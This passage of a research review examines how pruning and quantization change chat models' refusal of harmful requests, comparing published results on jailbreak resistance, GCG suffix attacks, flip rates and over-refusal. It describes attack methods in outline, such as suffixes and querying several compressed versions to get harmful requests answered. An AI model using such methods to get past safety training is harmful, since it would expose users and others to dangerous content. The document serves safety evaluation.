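The three Qwen2.5 models offer the best available comparison of model sizes because they come from the same family. With Wanda at 50%, the harmful-answer rate rose by 14.3 points for the 7-billion-weight model, 0.7 for the 14-billion one and 2.7 for the 32-billion one. With 2:4, the increases were 21.3, 10.3 and 3.0 points. SparseGPT at 50% kept the two larger models' rates close to those of their dense versions, and even with 2:4 neither rate rose by more than 3.3 points.

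This fits the more general finding that larger models tolerate pruning better. Egashira and colleagues don't give capability scores for the two larger pruned models, but von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) tested the newer Qwen3 family on school mathematics in *UNICOMP*, a comparison of compression methods. After Wanda removed 50% of the weights, the score fell from 41.3% to 4.8% for a model with 0.6 billion weights, from 88.0% to 63.0% for one with 8 billion, and from 89.3% to 79.0% for one with 14 billion. Larger models probably have more redundancy, so a pruning rule can remove more weights with little effect.

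Size doesn't fully explain the results, though. Gemma-2 and OLMo-2 are about as small as Qwen2.5-7B and also changed little with 50% of their weights removed. Comparing three models from one family also can't separate the effect of size from that of differences in training, and the 7-billion-weight model was the least safe of the three before pruning.

Hasan and colleagues tested only models with about 7 billion weights. If the trend in Qwen2.5 holds elsewhere, the benefits and harms they observed might be smaller in the larger models that most people use. Nobody seems to have tested the benefits at larger sizes.

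### Refusal declines along with general ability

Heavy pruning damages many abilities besides refusal. The next table compares the average score on five capability tests (academic subjects, science, everyday situations, programming and mathematics) with the rate of over-refusal. To measure over-refusal, Egashira and colleagues asked 1,500 ordinary questions and had GPT-4.1-mini label the refusals. All figures are percentages, and the pruning rule is Wanda.

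| Model | Capability, dense | 50% | 2:4 | Over-refusal, dense | 50% | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 57.0 | 37.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 44.8 | 22.1 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2 | 47.2 | 32.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 63.3 | 51.5 | 36.1 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

With 20% of weights removed, Wanda changed average capability by less than one point in all five models, and harmful-answer rates didn't detectably change. Every clear rise in harmful answers came with a capability loss of at least ten points, so anyone who properly tested a pruned model's capability would have had some warning.

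Some capability tests give more warning of lost resistance than others. With 50% of its weights removed, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers nearly three times as often. Its programming score fell from 68.9% to 37.8%, but its score on academic subjects fell only from 71.8% to 65.0%. Multiple-choice knowledge tests, which are common in pruning papers, would have made the model look almost intact.

Refusal seems to degrade along with everything else, and these results give no sign that Wanda removes it in particular. The tripling of harmful answers can't be compared directly with the 20% drop in capability because the two figures use different baselines. Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers to 92.3% of the harmful requests before pruning and 78.0% after, so it kept about 85% of its safe answers and 80% of its average capability. At 50%, all five models kept at least as large a share of their safe answers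 as of their capability. The same was true with 2:4 for every model except Mistral, which kept 53% of its safe answers and 55% of its capability. These shares aren't strictly comparable either, partly because guessing earns marks on multiple-choice tests and incoherent answers count as safe.

However, a model's capability loss is a poor predictor of how much refusal it will lose. With 50% of weights removed, OLMo-2 and Mistral lost nearly the same amount of capability (11.8 and 11.0 points), but harmful answers rose by 0.7 points in OLMo-2 and 9.7 in Mistral. Llama-3.1-8B lost far more capability than either, but its increase in harmful answers was between theirs. After 20% magnitude pruning, OLMo-2 lost 6.3 points of capability, mostly in mathematics, and gave one fewer harmful answer than before.

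With Wanda at 50%, over-refusal also rose in four of these five models and in both larger Qwen models, and with 2:4 it rose in all seven. The rates are low, but Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 0.5% to 2.9% on 1,500 questions is about five standard errors. Harmful answers and over-refusal both increased, which suggests that pruned models are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If pruning only made a model less inclined to refuse, over-refusal would fall. Some of the increase may instead come from the judge's instructions, under which an answer is a refusal if it cites the limits of a language model or asks for more information. A damaged model may do that because it can't answer the question.

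Under the heaviest pruning, it is unclear what the harmful-answer rate measures. After Wanda pruning in the 2:4 pattern, Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.8% on four-option academic questions, where guessing would score about 25%, and solved 1.6% of the mathematics problems. The judge still rated 29.3% of its answers harmful. These answers broke the usage policy the judge applied, but many were probably of little use to anyone.

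### A second set of harmful requests

Von Rad and colleagues tested two of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with different prompts and a different judge. They pruned both models with Wanda and SparseGPT, at 50% sparsity and in the 2:4 pattern, usually calibrating on web text from C4. Their measures include misuse refusal, which is the percentage of malicious requests that the model declines, and resistance to 1,300 jailbreak prompts. Higher scores are safer on both.

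| Pruning | Llama misuse refusal | Llama jailbreak resistance | Qwen misuse refusal | Qwen jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 86.97 | 86.97 | 90.97 | 86.97 |
| Wanda 50% | 77.85 | 90.97 | 85.86 | 35.00 |
| Wanda 2:4 | 59.54 | 90.97 | 83.82 | 81.94 |
| SparseGPT 50% | 80.07 | 87.14 | 81.94 | 35.00 |
| SparseGPT 2:4 | 68.31 | 90.97 | 79.39 | 81.94 |

Misuse refusal fell in all eight pruned models, and 2:4 pruning always reduced it more than unrestricted 50% pruning did. In Llama pruned to 50% with Wanda, refusal fell 9.1 points, almost the same as the 9.0-point rise in harmful answers that Egashira and colleagues found. Qwen's refusal fell 5.1 points, compared with the 14.3-point rise they found. The agreement in direction is reassuring because the two studies used different prompts, judges and calibration text.

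The jailbreak scores are hard to believe, so they matter less for the dispute over light pruning. If they are right, heavy pruning made Llama slightly harder to jailbreak, while Qwen's resistance collapsed at 50% and then mostly recovered under the more damaging 2:4 pattern. Qwen also got exactly the same scores under two different pruning rules.

These jailbreak scores may contain an error and shouldn't count as evidence either way. The ten scores take only five distinct values, and four of those match, to the second decimal place, misuse scores the study reports for these two models. Two of them are the dense models' misuse scores. A score of 90.97% can't be a simple share of 1,300 prompts, since 1,182 successes would give 90.92% and 1,183 would give 91.00%. Some misuse results may have ended up in the wrong column. The judge was also unreliable on jailbreak answers, agreeing with a human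 on only eight of 13.

Von Rad and colleagues describe Llama's safety as notably robust to compression because its combined safety score stayed at 95.7% or more of the dense model's after pruning. That score averages misuse refusal, jailbreak resistance and performance on the harmless questions in XSTest. With Wanda at 2:4, Llama's misuse refusal dropped from 87.0% to 59.5%, but gains on the other two measures offset more than half of that loss in the average.

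They also report that retained capability doesn't predict retained safety, with a rank correlation of −0.04 across 17 compressed models. For the eight pruned models, the correlation between retained knowledge and retained misuse refusal alone works out to 0.64. Eight models are too few to establish the relationship, but the result is consistent with refusal and ability declining together.

The XSTest results complicate the finding on over-refusal. After pruning with Wanda at 2:4, Llama handled more of the 200 harmless questions correctly (65%, up from 57%) and Qwen handled fewer (44%, down from 54%). Each change is at most about two standard errors. It is still unclear whether heavy pruning makes models more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful.

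### How much of the conflict does sparsity explain?

Studies of heavy pruning report harm because of how many weights they remove. Several small models start to answer more harmful requests when somewhere between 20% and 50% of their linear weights are removed, and no reliable result at 50% or 2:4 sparsity shows a general safety gain. Hasan and colleagues' claim about light pruning is therefore compatible with the harm at 50%. The level at which harm begins is unknown, since Egashira and colleagues tested nothing between 20% and 50%. It must vary between models, because some had barely changed by 50%.

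Sparsity doesn't explain the gain in resistance or where it ended. On direct requests, seven newer models showed no consistent improvement at 20% sparsity under any of three pruning rules. Llama-2 Chat became easier to jailbreak than its dense version once Wanda had removed 30% of its attention weights, or about 10% of all its linear weights. The newer models lost 20% of their linear weights with no detectable effect. Llama-2 Chat did lose a larger share of its attention weights, 30% compared with 20%, which might account for some of the difference. But the models and, above all, the prompts also differed. Llama-2 Chat's weakness at 30% appeared only with certain jailbreak templates, which HEx-PHI doesn't contain.

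## Does light pruning change how many harmful requests are refused, or only which ones?

When Egashira and colleagues used magnitude pruning to remove 20% of the linear weights from seven chat models, the number of harmful answers went from 206 to 208 out of 2,100. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared dense and pruned models prompt by prompt. Its results suggest that the total can stay about the same even when the outcomes of many prompts change, because the changes cancel out.

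### Flips in both directions

Li and colleagues pruned the linear layers of six chat models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, to 10% and 20% sparsity, except for the final layer, which scores the next token. They used magnitude pruning with a single threshold for the whole model, so layers with many small weights lost more. Each model answered the same 100 direct harmful requests, always choosing the most likely next token and stopping after 64 tokens. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of nine words or phrases, such as "I cannot", "sorry" or "illegal", so some of the changes they counted may be only in wording.

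They report the flip rate, which is the share of prompts whose outcome changed in either direction, and "safety erosion", which counts only unsafe flips, where the dense model refused and the pruned model answered. They don't report the rate of safe flips, where the dense model answered and the pruned model refused, but it equals the flip rate minus safety erosion.

This subtraction assumes that both rates are percentages of all 100 prompts. They very likely are, because all 24 erosion rates (12 for pruning and 12 for quantization) are whole numbers, and percentages of only the prompts that the dense model refused would rarely be whole numbers.

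| Model | 10%: unsafe flips | 10%: safe flips | 20%: unsafe flips | 20%: safe flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 35 | 44 | 40 |

At 20% sparsity, 84 of the 600 outcomes changed, but the models answered only four more harmful requests than before pruning. At 10%, 63 outcomes changed and the models answered seven fewer.

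An exact sign test shows whether any of the imbalances is larger than chance would produce if flips in both directions were equally likely. The most lopsided result at 20% is Qwen2.5-7B's, with seven unsafe flips and two safe ones. The chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction is

2 × [C(9,0) + C(9,1) + C(9,2)] / 2⁹ = 92 / 512 ≈ 0.18

At 20% pruning, the other five models have p-values between 0.54 and 0.83. At 10%, three models had as many safe flips as unsafe ones, and the smallest p-value is 0.25, for Gemma, which had three safe flips and no unsafe ones. Egashira and colleagues didn't find Qwen2.5-7B's lean towards compliance either. In their experiment, the model gave one more harmful answer in 300 after 20% magnitude pruning.

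The test has little power with so few flips. Nine flips would have to split eight to one to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Pooling the six models at 20% gives a net increase in answered requests of 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about three points either way. The true margin may be wider, since all six models faced the same prompts. Pruning could therefore slightly reduce or slightly increase refusals on average. The balance moved towards unsafe flips by 11 prompts out of 600 between 10% and 20%, but that could also be due to chance.

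### Do these results show degraded guardrails?

Li and colleagues conclude that compression "systematically degrades guardrails". Their safety erosion rate can't establish this, because it counts only flips in one direction and so can never fall below zero. Any change that alters some of a model's answers will almost certainly produce a positive rate, even if it makes the model refuse more often overall. Elsewhere in the article, they say that compression may weaken, preserve or improve a security property, which fits their data better.

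The quantization results lean, if anything, the other way. The six models had 19 unsafe flips and 24 safe ones with 8-bit weights, and 34 unsafe and 46 safe with 4-bit weights. The two most lopsided splits in the experiment came from Llama-3.2-1B, which had 2 unsafe and 10 safe flips at 8 bits (p ≈ 0.04) and 5 unsafe and 16 safe at 4 bits (p ≈ 0.03). One or two results like these could easily occur by chance among 24 comparisons, so they are only weak evidence that quantization made the model safer.

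Li and colleagues also attribute the unsafe flips in Mistral and Qwen to the loss of small weights that refusal depends on. This is hard to reconcile with Mistral's results, because the 8-bit version lost no weights and still had six unsafe flips, compared with seven after pruning at either level. Phi had eight unsafe flips at 8 bits and ten after 20% pruning. A general sensitivity to small changes in the weights would explain the results for Mistral and Phi at least as well.

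The paper proposes a model's uncertainty about its first token as a warning sign, but this doesn't track the number of flips either. At 20% sparsity, uncertainty fell in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi, the two models with the most flips, and rose in Gemma, which had the fewest.

When compression weakens refusal, the drop can be obvious in the total number of refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 11 models quantized to 4 bits with two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ. In seven of them, refusal fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the measured quality of ordinary answers stayed stable or improved. A 12-point fall in Li and colleagues' test would mean at least 12 more unsafe flips than safe ones, but the largest difference they found was five.

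The evidence that light pruning changes which requests a model refuses is much stronger than the evidence that it changes how many. The number of changed responses varies a lot between models. At 20% sparsity, Llama-3.2-1B changed its response to 24 prompts and the larger Llama-3.1-8B to 11. Gemma-2-2B changed its response to only six, though it is much closer in size to Llama-3.2-1B.

### Why unsafe flips matter when the total is unchanged

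The total number of refusals probably matters most to the average user of a pruned model, since it determines how often harmful requests get answered. But a company that tested the dense model and shipped the pruned one would have the wrong result for every prompt that switched between refused and answered, which is nearly a quarter of the test prompts for Llama-3.2-1B at 20% sparsity.

Harmful requests also differ in how much damage an answer could do. If a pruned model starts to explain how to make a poison, a new refusal to write an insulting joke doesn't make up for it. A deployer who has promised that a model will refuse certain requests needs to test those requests again on the pruned copy, even if the overall refusal rate hasn't fallen.

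Attackers may benefit from access to several versions of a model. Someone who can query both the dense and the 20%-pruned version of Llama-3.2-1B needs only one of them to answer, so the 14 unsafe flips add 14 test requests that they can get answered. The ten safe flips don't reduce the total, because the dense model still answers those prompts. Adding the 8-bit, 4-bit and 10%-pruned versions would bring the increase to between 14 and 30, depending on how much the flips overlap. This matters most for services that run different versions behind the same interface, because an attacker who has the weights can train the refusals away.

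Li and colleagues don't list the prompts that flipped, so it's unclear how serious the unsafe flips are. They probably involve mostly borderline requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, repeatedly asked dense models the same harmful questions and found that the answers were unstable for 89% of copyright-related requests but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Prompts with obviously harmful words such as "bomb" also tended to get more consistent answers. If pruning affects the same sort of prompts, many unsafe flips will involve requests that the model didn't reliably refuse even before pruning.

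### How much changes without any pruning?

Larsen's experiment also gives a baseline for the number of flips. He put 876 direct harmful requests to four dense models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and the seed fixes the random draws. Labels can vary even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token and the seed should make no difference. Small rounding differences on the graphics processor can change the text, and the judge (Claude 3.5 Haiku) sometimes gave different labels to identical answers.

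Two of his models also appear in Li and colleagues' experiment. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose label changed.

| Comparison | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Any change across five dense runs, temperature 0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Any change across five dense runs, temperature 1 | 23.6 | 22.8 |
| Dense against 10% sparsity, most likely token | 4 | 4 |
| Dense against 20% sparsity, most likely token | 11 | 9 |

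The rows aren't directly comparable. Larsen used three labels (refuse, partly comply and comply) and counted a change if any of five runs differed, while Li and colleagues used two labels and compared two versions of a model. Both differences make Larsen's figures larger.

In a closer comparison, using Llama-3.1-8B at temperature zero, a single run matched the majority label of the five runs for 98.7% of prompts, as scored by a different judge. At that rate, two runs would disagree on at most about 2.6% of prompts. The 11 flips in 100 at 20% sparsity are well above that, but the four at 10% may be hardly more than a rerun of the dense model would produce. Li and colleagues don't report rerunning the dense model. Their setup may have been perfectly repeatable, in which case pruning caused even the four flips.

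At temperature 1, a single run matched the majority for only 90.3% of prompts, so sampling at that temperature changes about as many outcomes as 20% pruning does. An attacker can also exploit this instability in a dense model by repeating a question. In the cases where Larsen saw at least one full answer, getting one took a median of about two attempts. For a deployer who samples at high temperature, light pruning may add modestly to the existing unpredictability.

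### What does random noise of the same size do?

Sampling doesn't change the weights, so it can't show whether flips from pruning depend on which weights are removed. A better comparison changes the weights by the same amount as pruning, but in a random pattern. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) made this kind of comparison for quantization, using three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each.

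He first tested 8-bit copies, which assigned almost the same probabilities to ordinary replies as the originals. He started each reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue, which leaves many replies close to the boundary between refusing and complying. The 8-bit copies changed the judged label for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of 562 harmful requests, but no model's rate of harmful answers changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. Regenerating 100 replies from the same weights gave identical text in the two models he checked, so the tiny weight changes caused the flips. Li and colleagues' pruning results also show many flips but little net change.

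At 4 bits, two models did shift, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 6.2 percentage points more often. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8% on 400 jailbreak prompts without a prepared opening. Of the 67 prompts whose label changed, 54 went from compliance to non-compliance and 13 went the other way, a split far too uneven to be explained by chance.

Kaya tested whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. For each model, he made six random versions of the rounding error (the difference between each 4-bit weight and the original). He made three by shuffling the errors within small groups of weights, and three by replacing them with normally distributed noise of the same overall size in each row. On average, the random versions changed compliance by +0.4 points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama, both consistent with zero. When he reversed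 the sign of the real error, the estimated shifts also reversed, although neither reversed shift was significant by itself. The direction of each shift therefore depended on the specific pattern of rounding errors.

The average change was near zero, but individual random disturbances had larger effects. Compliance with jailbreaks changed by −7.3, −6.0, −1.0, +0.3, +0.8 and +6.5 points in the six versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Sampling error explains some of this spread, but the intervals for the three largest changes exclude zero. A single random disturbance can apparently make a model several points safer or less safe purely by chance.

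That spread makes Hasan and colleagues' result harder to interpret. Their 8.5-point gain in jailbreak resistance for Llama-2 Chat is only slightly larger than the biggest random gain in Llama-3.2-3B. They tested one set of removed weights at each sparsity, and these sets must overlap heavily, because most weights that score low enough to be removed at 10% are also removed at 20%. The three levels are therefore closer to one trial than to three independent ones. The gain could be real for the particular models they made but not hold for light pruning in general. This is only a possibility, since Kaya studied a different model and a different kind of compression.

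The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless jailbreak-style requests that Kaya tested, so its apparent gain did not come from recognizing harm better. Li and colleagues tested no harmless requests, so some of their safe flips may also have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

### Has anyone run this control for pruning?

The equivalent for pruning would be to remove the same share of weights at random, then count how many harmful requests change from refused to answered and how many change from answered to refused. No published study seems to have done this at light sparsity.

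Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing this in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. As a baseline for more selective methods, they removed random weights from Llama-2-7B Chat. Removing only 10% of the weights lowered average accuracy on six language tests from 58% to below 50% and noticeably reduced safety. They report attack success rates, but not how many individual requests switched between being refused and being answered.

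This looks like evidence that ordinary pruning rules protect refusal, but random removal is a much larger disturbance than magnitude pruning. If a layer's weights follow a normal distribution around zero, the smallest 20% hold only about 0.4% of the sum of squared weights, while a random 20% hold 20%. Relative to the size of the whole weight matrix, the two changes are

Magnitude: √0.0042 ≈ 6.5%

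Random: √0.20 ≈ 45%

Random removal thus changes the weights about seven times as much as magnitude pruning does at 20% sparsity, and about 14 times as much at 10%. The 4-bit rounding in Kaya's experiment changed the weights by about 9%, which is much closer to the change from magnitude pruning at 20%, so his noise results are probably a better guide to light pruning than random removal is.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, matched their random removals for weight size as well as number. In three random draws, harmfulness under several jailbreaks was indistinguishable from the dense model's. But these draws removed only about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights, at least 10,000 times fewer than 10% pruning, so the lack of effect is unsurprising.

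Removing whole units at random can change how often a model refuses. *SafeEvo* (2026), a study of the components behind refusal, zeroed randomly chosen units in the linear layers as a control. Refusal fell from 55% to 38% in Llama-3-8B and from 61% to 23% in Qwen2.5-7B, but rose from 36% to 42% in Mistral. Each figure comes from a single random draw, and deleting whole units is structured pruning, so the sizes of these changes don't apply to removing scattered weights.

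The best comparison of unstructured pruning with noise uses ordinary text. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared magnitude pruning, Wanda, SparseGPT and other compression methods with normally distributed weight noise. When a dense model's top two candidates for the next token were nearly tied, compression reduced the leading token's advantage about as often as it increased it (50.4% of the time at the median). For a given overall change in the model's predictions, the pruning methods also moved these close decisions about as much as noise did. This supports the view that light pruning acts much like noise on close decisions, but it doesn't settle the question for refusal. The leading token sometimes starts a refusal and sometimes an answer, so pruning could favour one of these even if it helps and hurts the leading token equally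 often.

A fair control for magnitude pruning could take the changes that pruning makes to each row of weights and shuffle them within that row, as Kaya did with rounding errors. Removing other weights of the same size isn't an option, because pruning has already removed all the smallest ones. Reversing the sign of the changes would double the small weights instead of deleting them. If a model refused more after pruning and less after this doubling, while several shuffled versions averaged no change, the increase in refusals would depend on which weights were pruned.

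## How much depends on the pruning rule and the calibration text?

Kaya's quantization results suggest that changing a model's weights by the same overall amount can make it refuse more or less, depending on the exact pattern of changes. In pruning, that pattern depends on the pruning rule and on the calibration text, if the rule uses any. Chhabra and Khalili varied both in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which is mainly about how compression alters the refusal direction.

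They pruned all linear layers in every block of Llama-2-7B Chat and Llama-3-8B Instruct to 50% sparsity. They used magnitude pruning and two versions of Wanda, one calibrated on refusals and the other on ordinary instructions. The refusal text consists of harmful instructions from AdvBench, each followed by Llama-2 Chat's refusal. The ordinary text comes from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, with safety-related prompts removed.

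Each model then received 100 other AdvBench prompts in four tests. The first took one answer per plain prompt, without the markers that normally surround a user's message in a chat. The next two took five answers per prompt under altered sampling settings, one without the markers and one with them. The last added suffixes, which are strings of text found by the GCG attack. An answer counted as a successful attack if it contained none of 15 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". The table gives attack success rates in percent.

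| Model and pruning | Direct, no markers | Sampled, no markers | Sampled, with markers | With suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, dense | 16 | 27.0 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Llama-2, Wanda on refusals | 17 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 13 |
| Llama-2, Wanda on ordinary instructions | 17 | 31.6 | 2.2 | 24 |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 60 | 49.6 | 1.0 | 35 |
| Llama-3, dense | 1 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 1 |
| Llama-3, Wanda on refusals | 1 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 4 |
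| Llama-3, Wanda on ordinary instructions | 4 | 12.0 | 11.2 | 13 |

There is no magnitude result for Llama-3 because magnitude pruning damaged its general performance too badly.

### Magnitude pruning did the most damage

On direct requests, Wanda left Llama-2's attack success rate almost unchanged with either calibration text, while magnitude pruning raised it from 16% to 60%. Both rules removed half the weights, so the choice of rule matters at this sparsity.

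The 60% figure applies only when the chat markers are missing. With the markers in place, the magnitude-pruned model failed to refuse in five of 500 sampled answers, compared with three for the dense model and 11 for Wanda calibrated on ordinary instructions. Someone sending it plain harmful requests through a normal chat interface would hardly have noticed a difference. Anyone who has the weights can easily leave out the markers, but doing so makes the result harder to interpret, because a model may treat an unmarked request as a passage to continue. The phrase list counts any continuation without a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if it is useless.

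The suffix test is better evidence against magnitude pruning, because that test apparently kept the markers. The attack worked on nine prompts before magnitude pruning and on 35 after. Chhabra and Khalili ran GCG on the dense models and reused the best suffixes on the pruned ones, so an attacker who searched for suffixes directly on a pruned model would probably succeed on more prompts.

Magnitude pruning also reduced Llama-2's general ability the most. The model's average accuracy on five language tests was 53.6% after magnitude pruning, compared with 59.5% after Wanda calibrated on refusals and 61.2% after Wanda calibrated on ordinary instructions. The difference between the rules may therefore reflect how much each one damages the model overall, rather than a specific effect on refusal.

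### How calibration text changes which weights go

Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by a feature norm computed from the calibration text. After pruning one block, the software recomputes that block's output before pruning the next, so the text also affects later blocks through the layers already pruned.

Magnitude pruning has no norms to change, so calibration can neither protect refusal nor harm it.

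Suppose that the original norms for the earlier row of four weights came from ordinary text and that refusals produce norms of 2, 1, 1 and 3.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Norm on ordinary text | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Wanda score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Norm on refusals | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Wanda score | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

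Wanda removes the weights 0.9 and −0.5 when calibrated on ordinary text, but it removes −0.5 and 0.3 when calibrated on refusals, which give 0.9 the highest score in the row.

If feature 1 helps the model recognise harmful requests, calibrating on ordinary text deletes the weight that carries its signal. Assuming the features are uncorrelated, the squared error on the refusal text is 1.8² + 0.5² = 3.49 when calibrating on ordinary text and 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34 when calibrating on refusal text. However, calibrating on refusal text gives a larger squared error on ordinary text, 0.5² + 1.2² = 1.69 compared with 1.06.

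Wanda compares weights only within a row, so only the ratios between activation norms matter. Doubling every norm would not change which weights are pruned. Calibration texts that activate the features in similar proportions should therefore produce similar pruned models, even if the texts read quite differently.

The example also suggests why calibration text might matter less under light pruning. If Wanda removed only one weight from the row, it would remove −0.5 when calibrated on ordinary text and 0.3 when calibrated on refusals, keeping the 0.9 weight in both cases. The squared errors on the refusal text would be 0.25 and 0.09, a much smaller gap than the one between 3.49 and 0.34.

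### Did calibrating on refusals protect refusal?

Calibrating Wanda on refusal text gave a lower attack success rate than calibrating it on ordinary instructions in seven of eight comparisons, and the same rate in the eighth. The gaps were largest on the suffix test, at 11 percentage points for Llama-2 and nine for Llama-3.

With 100 prompts per model, neither gap is conclusive on its own. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.07 for Llama-2 (13 against 24) and p ≈ 0.04 for Llama-3 (4 against 13). Across both models, the suffixes succeeded 17 times out of 200 with refusal calibration and 37 times out of 200 with ordinary instructions. That difference is about 2.9 standard errors, so the effect is probably real for these prompts and suffixes.

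A bigger problem is that AdvBench supplied both the refusal text and the test prompts. Chhabra and Khalili kept the two sets separate, so no prompt should appear in both, but the sets have the same style and cover similar topics. Wanda may have kept weights that respond to short, blatant AdvBench instructions rather than to harmful requests in general. This gives refusal calibration an advantage that it might lose on other requests, or on jailbreak templates like those Hasan and colleagues used.

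The overlap can't have distorted the other comparisons in the same way, because magnitude pruning uses no text and Alpaca is unrelated to AdvBench. The contrast between 24% and 35% with suffixes is therefore fairer than the one between 13% and 24%, but it is less certain, since the difference is about 1.7 standard errors.

Neither version of Wanda in the experiment used web pages, the usual calibration text. Ordinary instructions have the form of a question and an answer, which might preserve a chat model's behaviour better than web pages would. The loss of safety with web pages could therefore be higher than 24%, though it could also be lower.

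The refusals used as calibration text for Llama-3 seem to have been written by Llama-2. Attack success rates were still lower with them than with ordinary instructions in all four tests. If that result holds up, someone pruning a model might not need to collect that model's own refusals first.

### What the protection cost

These are the pruned models' accuracies in percent.

| Test | Llama-2, refusals | Llama-2, instructions | Llama-2, magnitude | Llama-3, refusals | Llama-3, instructions |
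|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 68.5 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 36.0 | 40.5 | 34.0 | 44.5 | 45.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 76.0 | 79.0 | 69.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 63.0 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 71.0 | 67.5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 54.0 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
| Average | 59.5 | 61.2 | 53.6 | 61.4 | 61.7 |

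Calibrating on refusal text instead of ordinary instructions lowered scores by an average of 1.7 points for Llama-2 and 0.3 for Llama-3. Scores rose on some tests and fell on others, so the true loss may be close to zero or a few points. None of the five tests covers programming or mathematics, where calibration text tends to matter most.

Over-refusal might be the more important drawback. Chhabra and Khalili didn't test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they can't rule out that refusal calibration simply made the models refuse more readily.

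*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) gives a reason to check whether calibration text affects refusal. The researchers removed whole layers from small language models and then briefly retrained them on selected text. Before pruning, a Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of benign ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety text reproduced this behaviour, including the over-refusal. Without safety text in the mixture, the model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of benign ones. Retraining is a much stronger intervention than calibration, and removing layers is structured pruning, so these numbers don't apply to Wanda. The experiment does show that the choice of text can raise or lower refusals of unsafe and benign prompts together.

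No other recent study seems to vary the calibration text of an ordinary unstructured pruning rule and then measure refusal. Most evidence on calibration text concerns other abilities.

### What calibration text does to other abilities

Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, tested Llama-2 Chat with 7 billion weights, the same model that showed the largest gain in jailbreak resistance. They removed half its weights with Wanda and with SparseGPT, calibrating each rule separately on four large collections of text used to train language models. The unpruned model averaged 45.4% on nine reasoning and comprehension tasks. Depending on the calibration text, the average fell to between 36.2% and 38.2% with Wanda and between 39.0% and 39.7% with SparseGPT. On the same text, SparseGPT scored 1.5 to 3.4 points higher than Wanda, so the choice of rule mattered somewhat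 more than the choice among these broadly similar collections.

They also found that the format of the calibration text matters. Average accuracy was 17.5 points lower when they calibrated on isolated mathematics questions, with padding to fill the remaining space, than when they used strings of questions with answers. Calibrating on a task's own data didn't always help with that task, so adding refusals to the calibration text might not preserve refusal.

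Later studies that used more varied calibration text and tested harder skills found larger effects. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights from Llama-3.1-8B. When calibrated on C4 web text, the pruned model kept 60.7% of the dense model's score on general language ability but only 0.4% of its score on programming. When calibrated on an equal mixture of general, commonsense, programming and mathematics text, it kept 59.7% of the general language score and 52.3% of the programming score.

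Average scores can easily hide this. Across four calibration texts, including those two, accuracy on a pair of commonsense tests varied by only 2.85 points. If refusal behaves like programming, a model could keep its scores on the usual tests but lose refusal because the calibration text contained no refusals. Xu and colleagues left safety for future work.

Von Rad and colleagues obtained a similar result with reasoning problems. Pruning Llama-3.1-8B to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT reduced its score on school mathematics from 76.8% to 36.9% when the calibration text was the default web text, but only to 55.0% when it was a mixture of mathematics and science questions. The same change of text raised the pruned model's score on academic subjects from 48.3% to 56.9%. They reported no safety results for models calibrated on the mixture, so it is unclear whether the change also affected how often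 the models refused.

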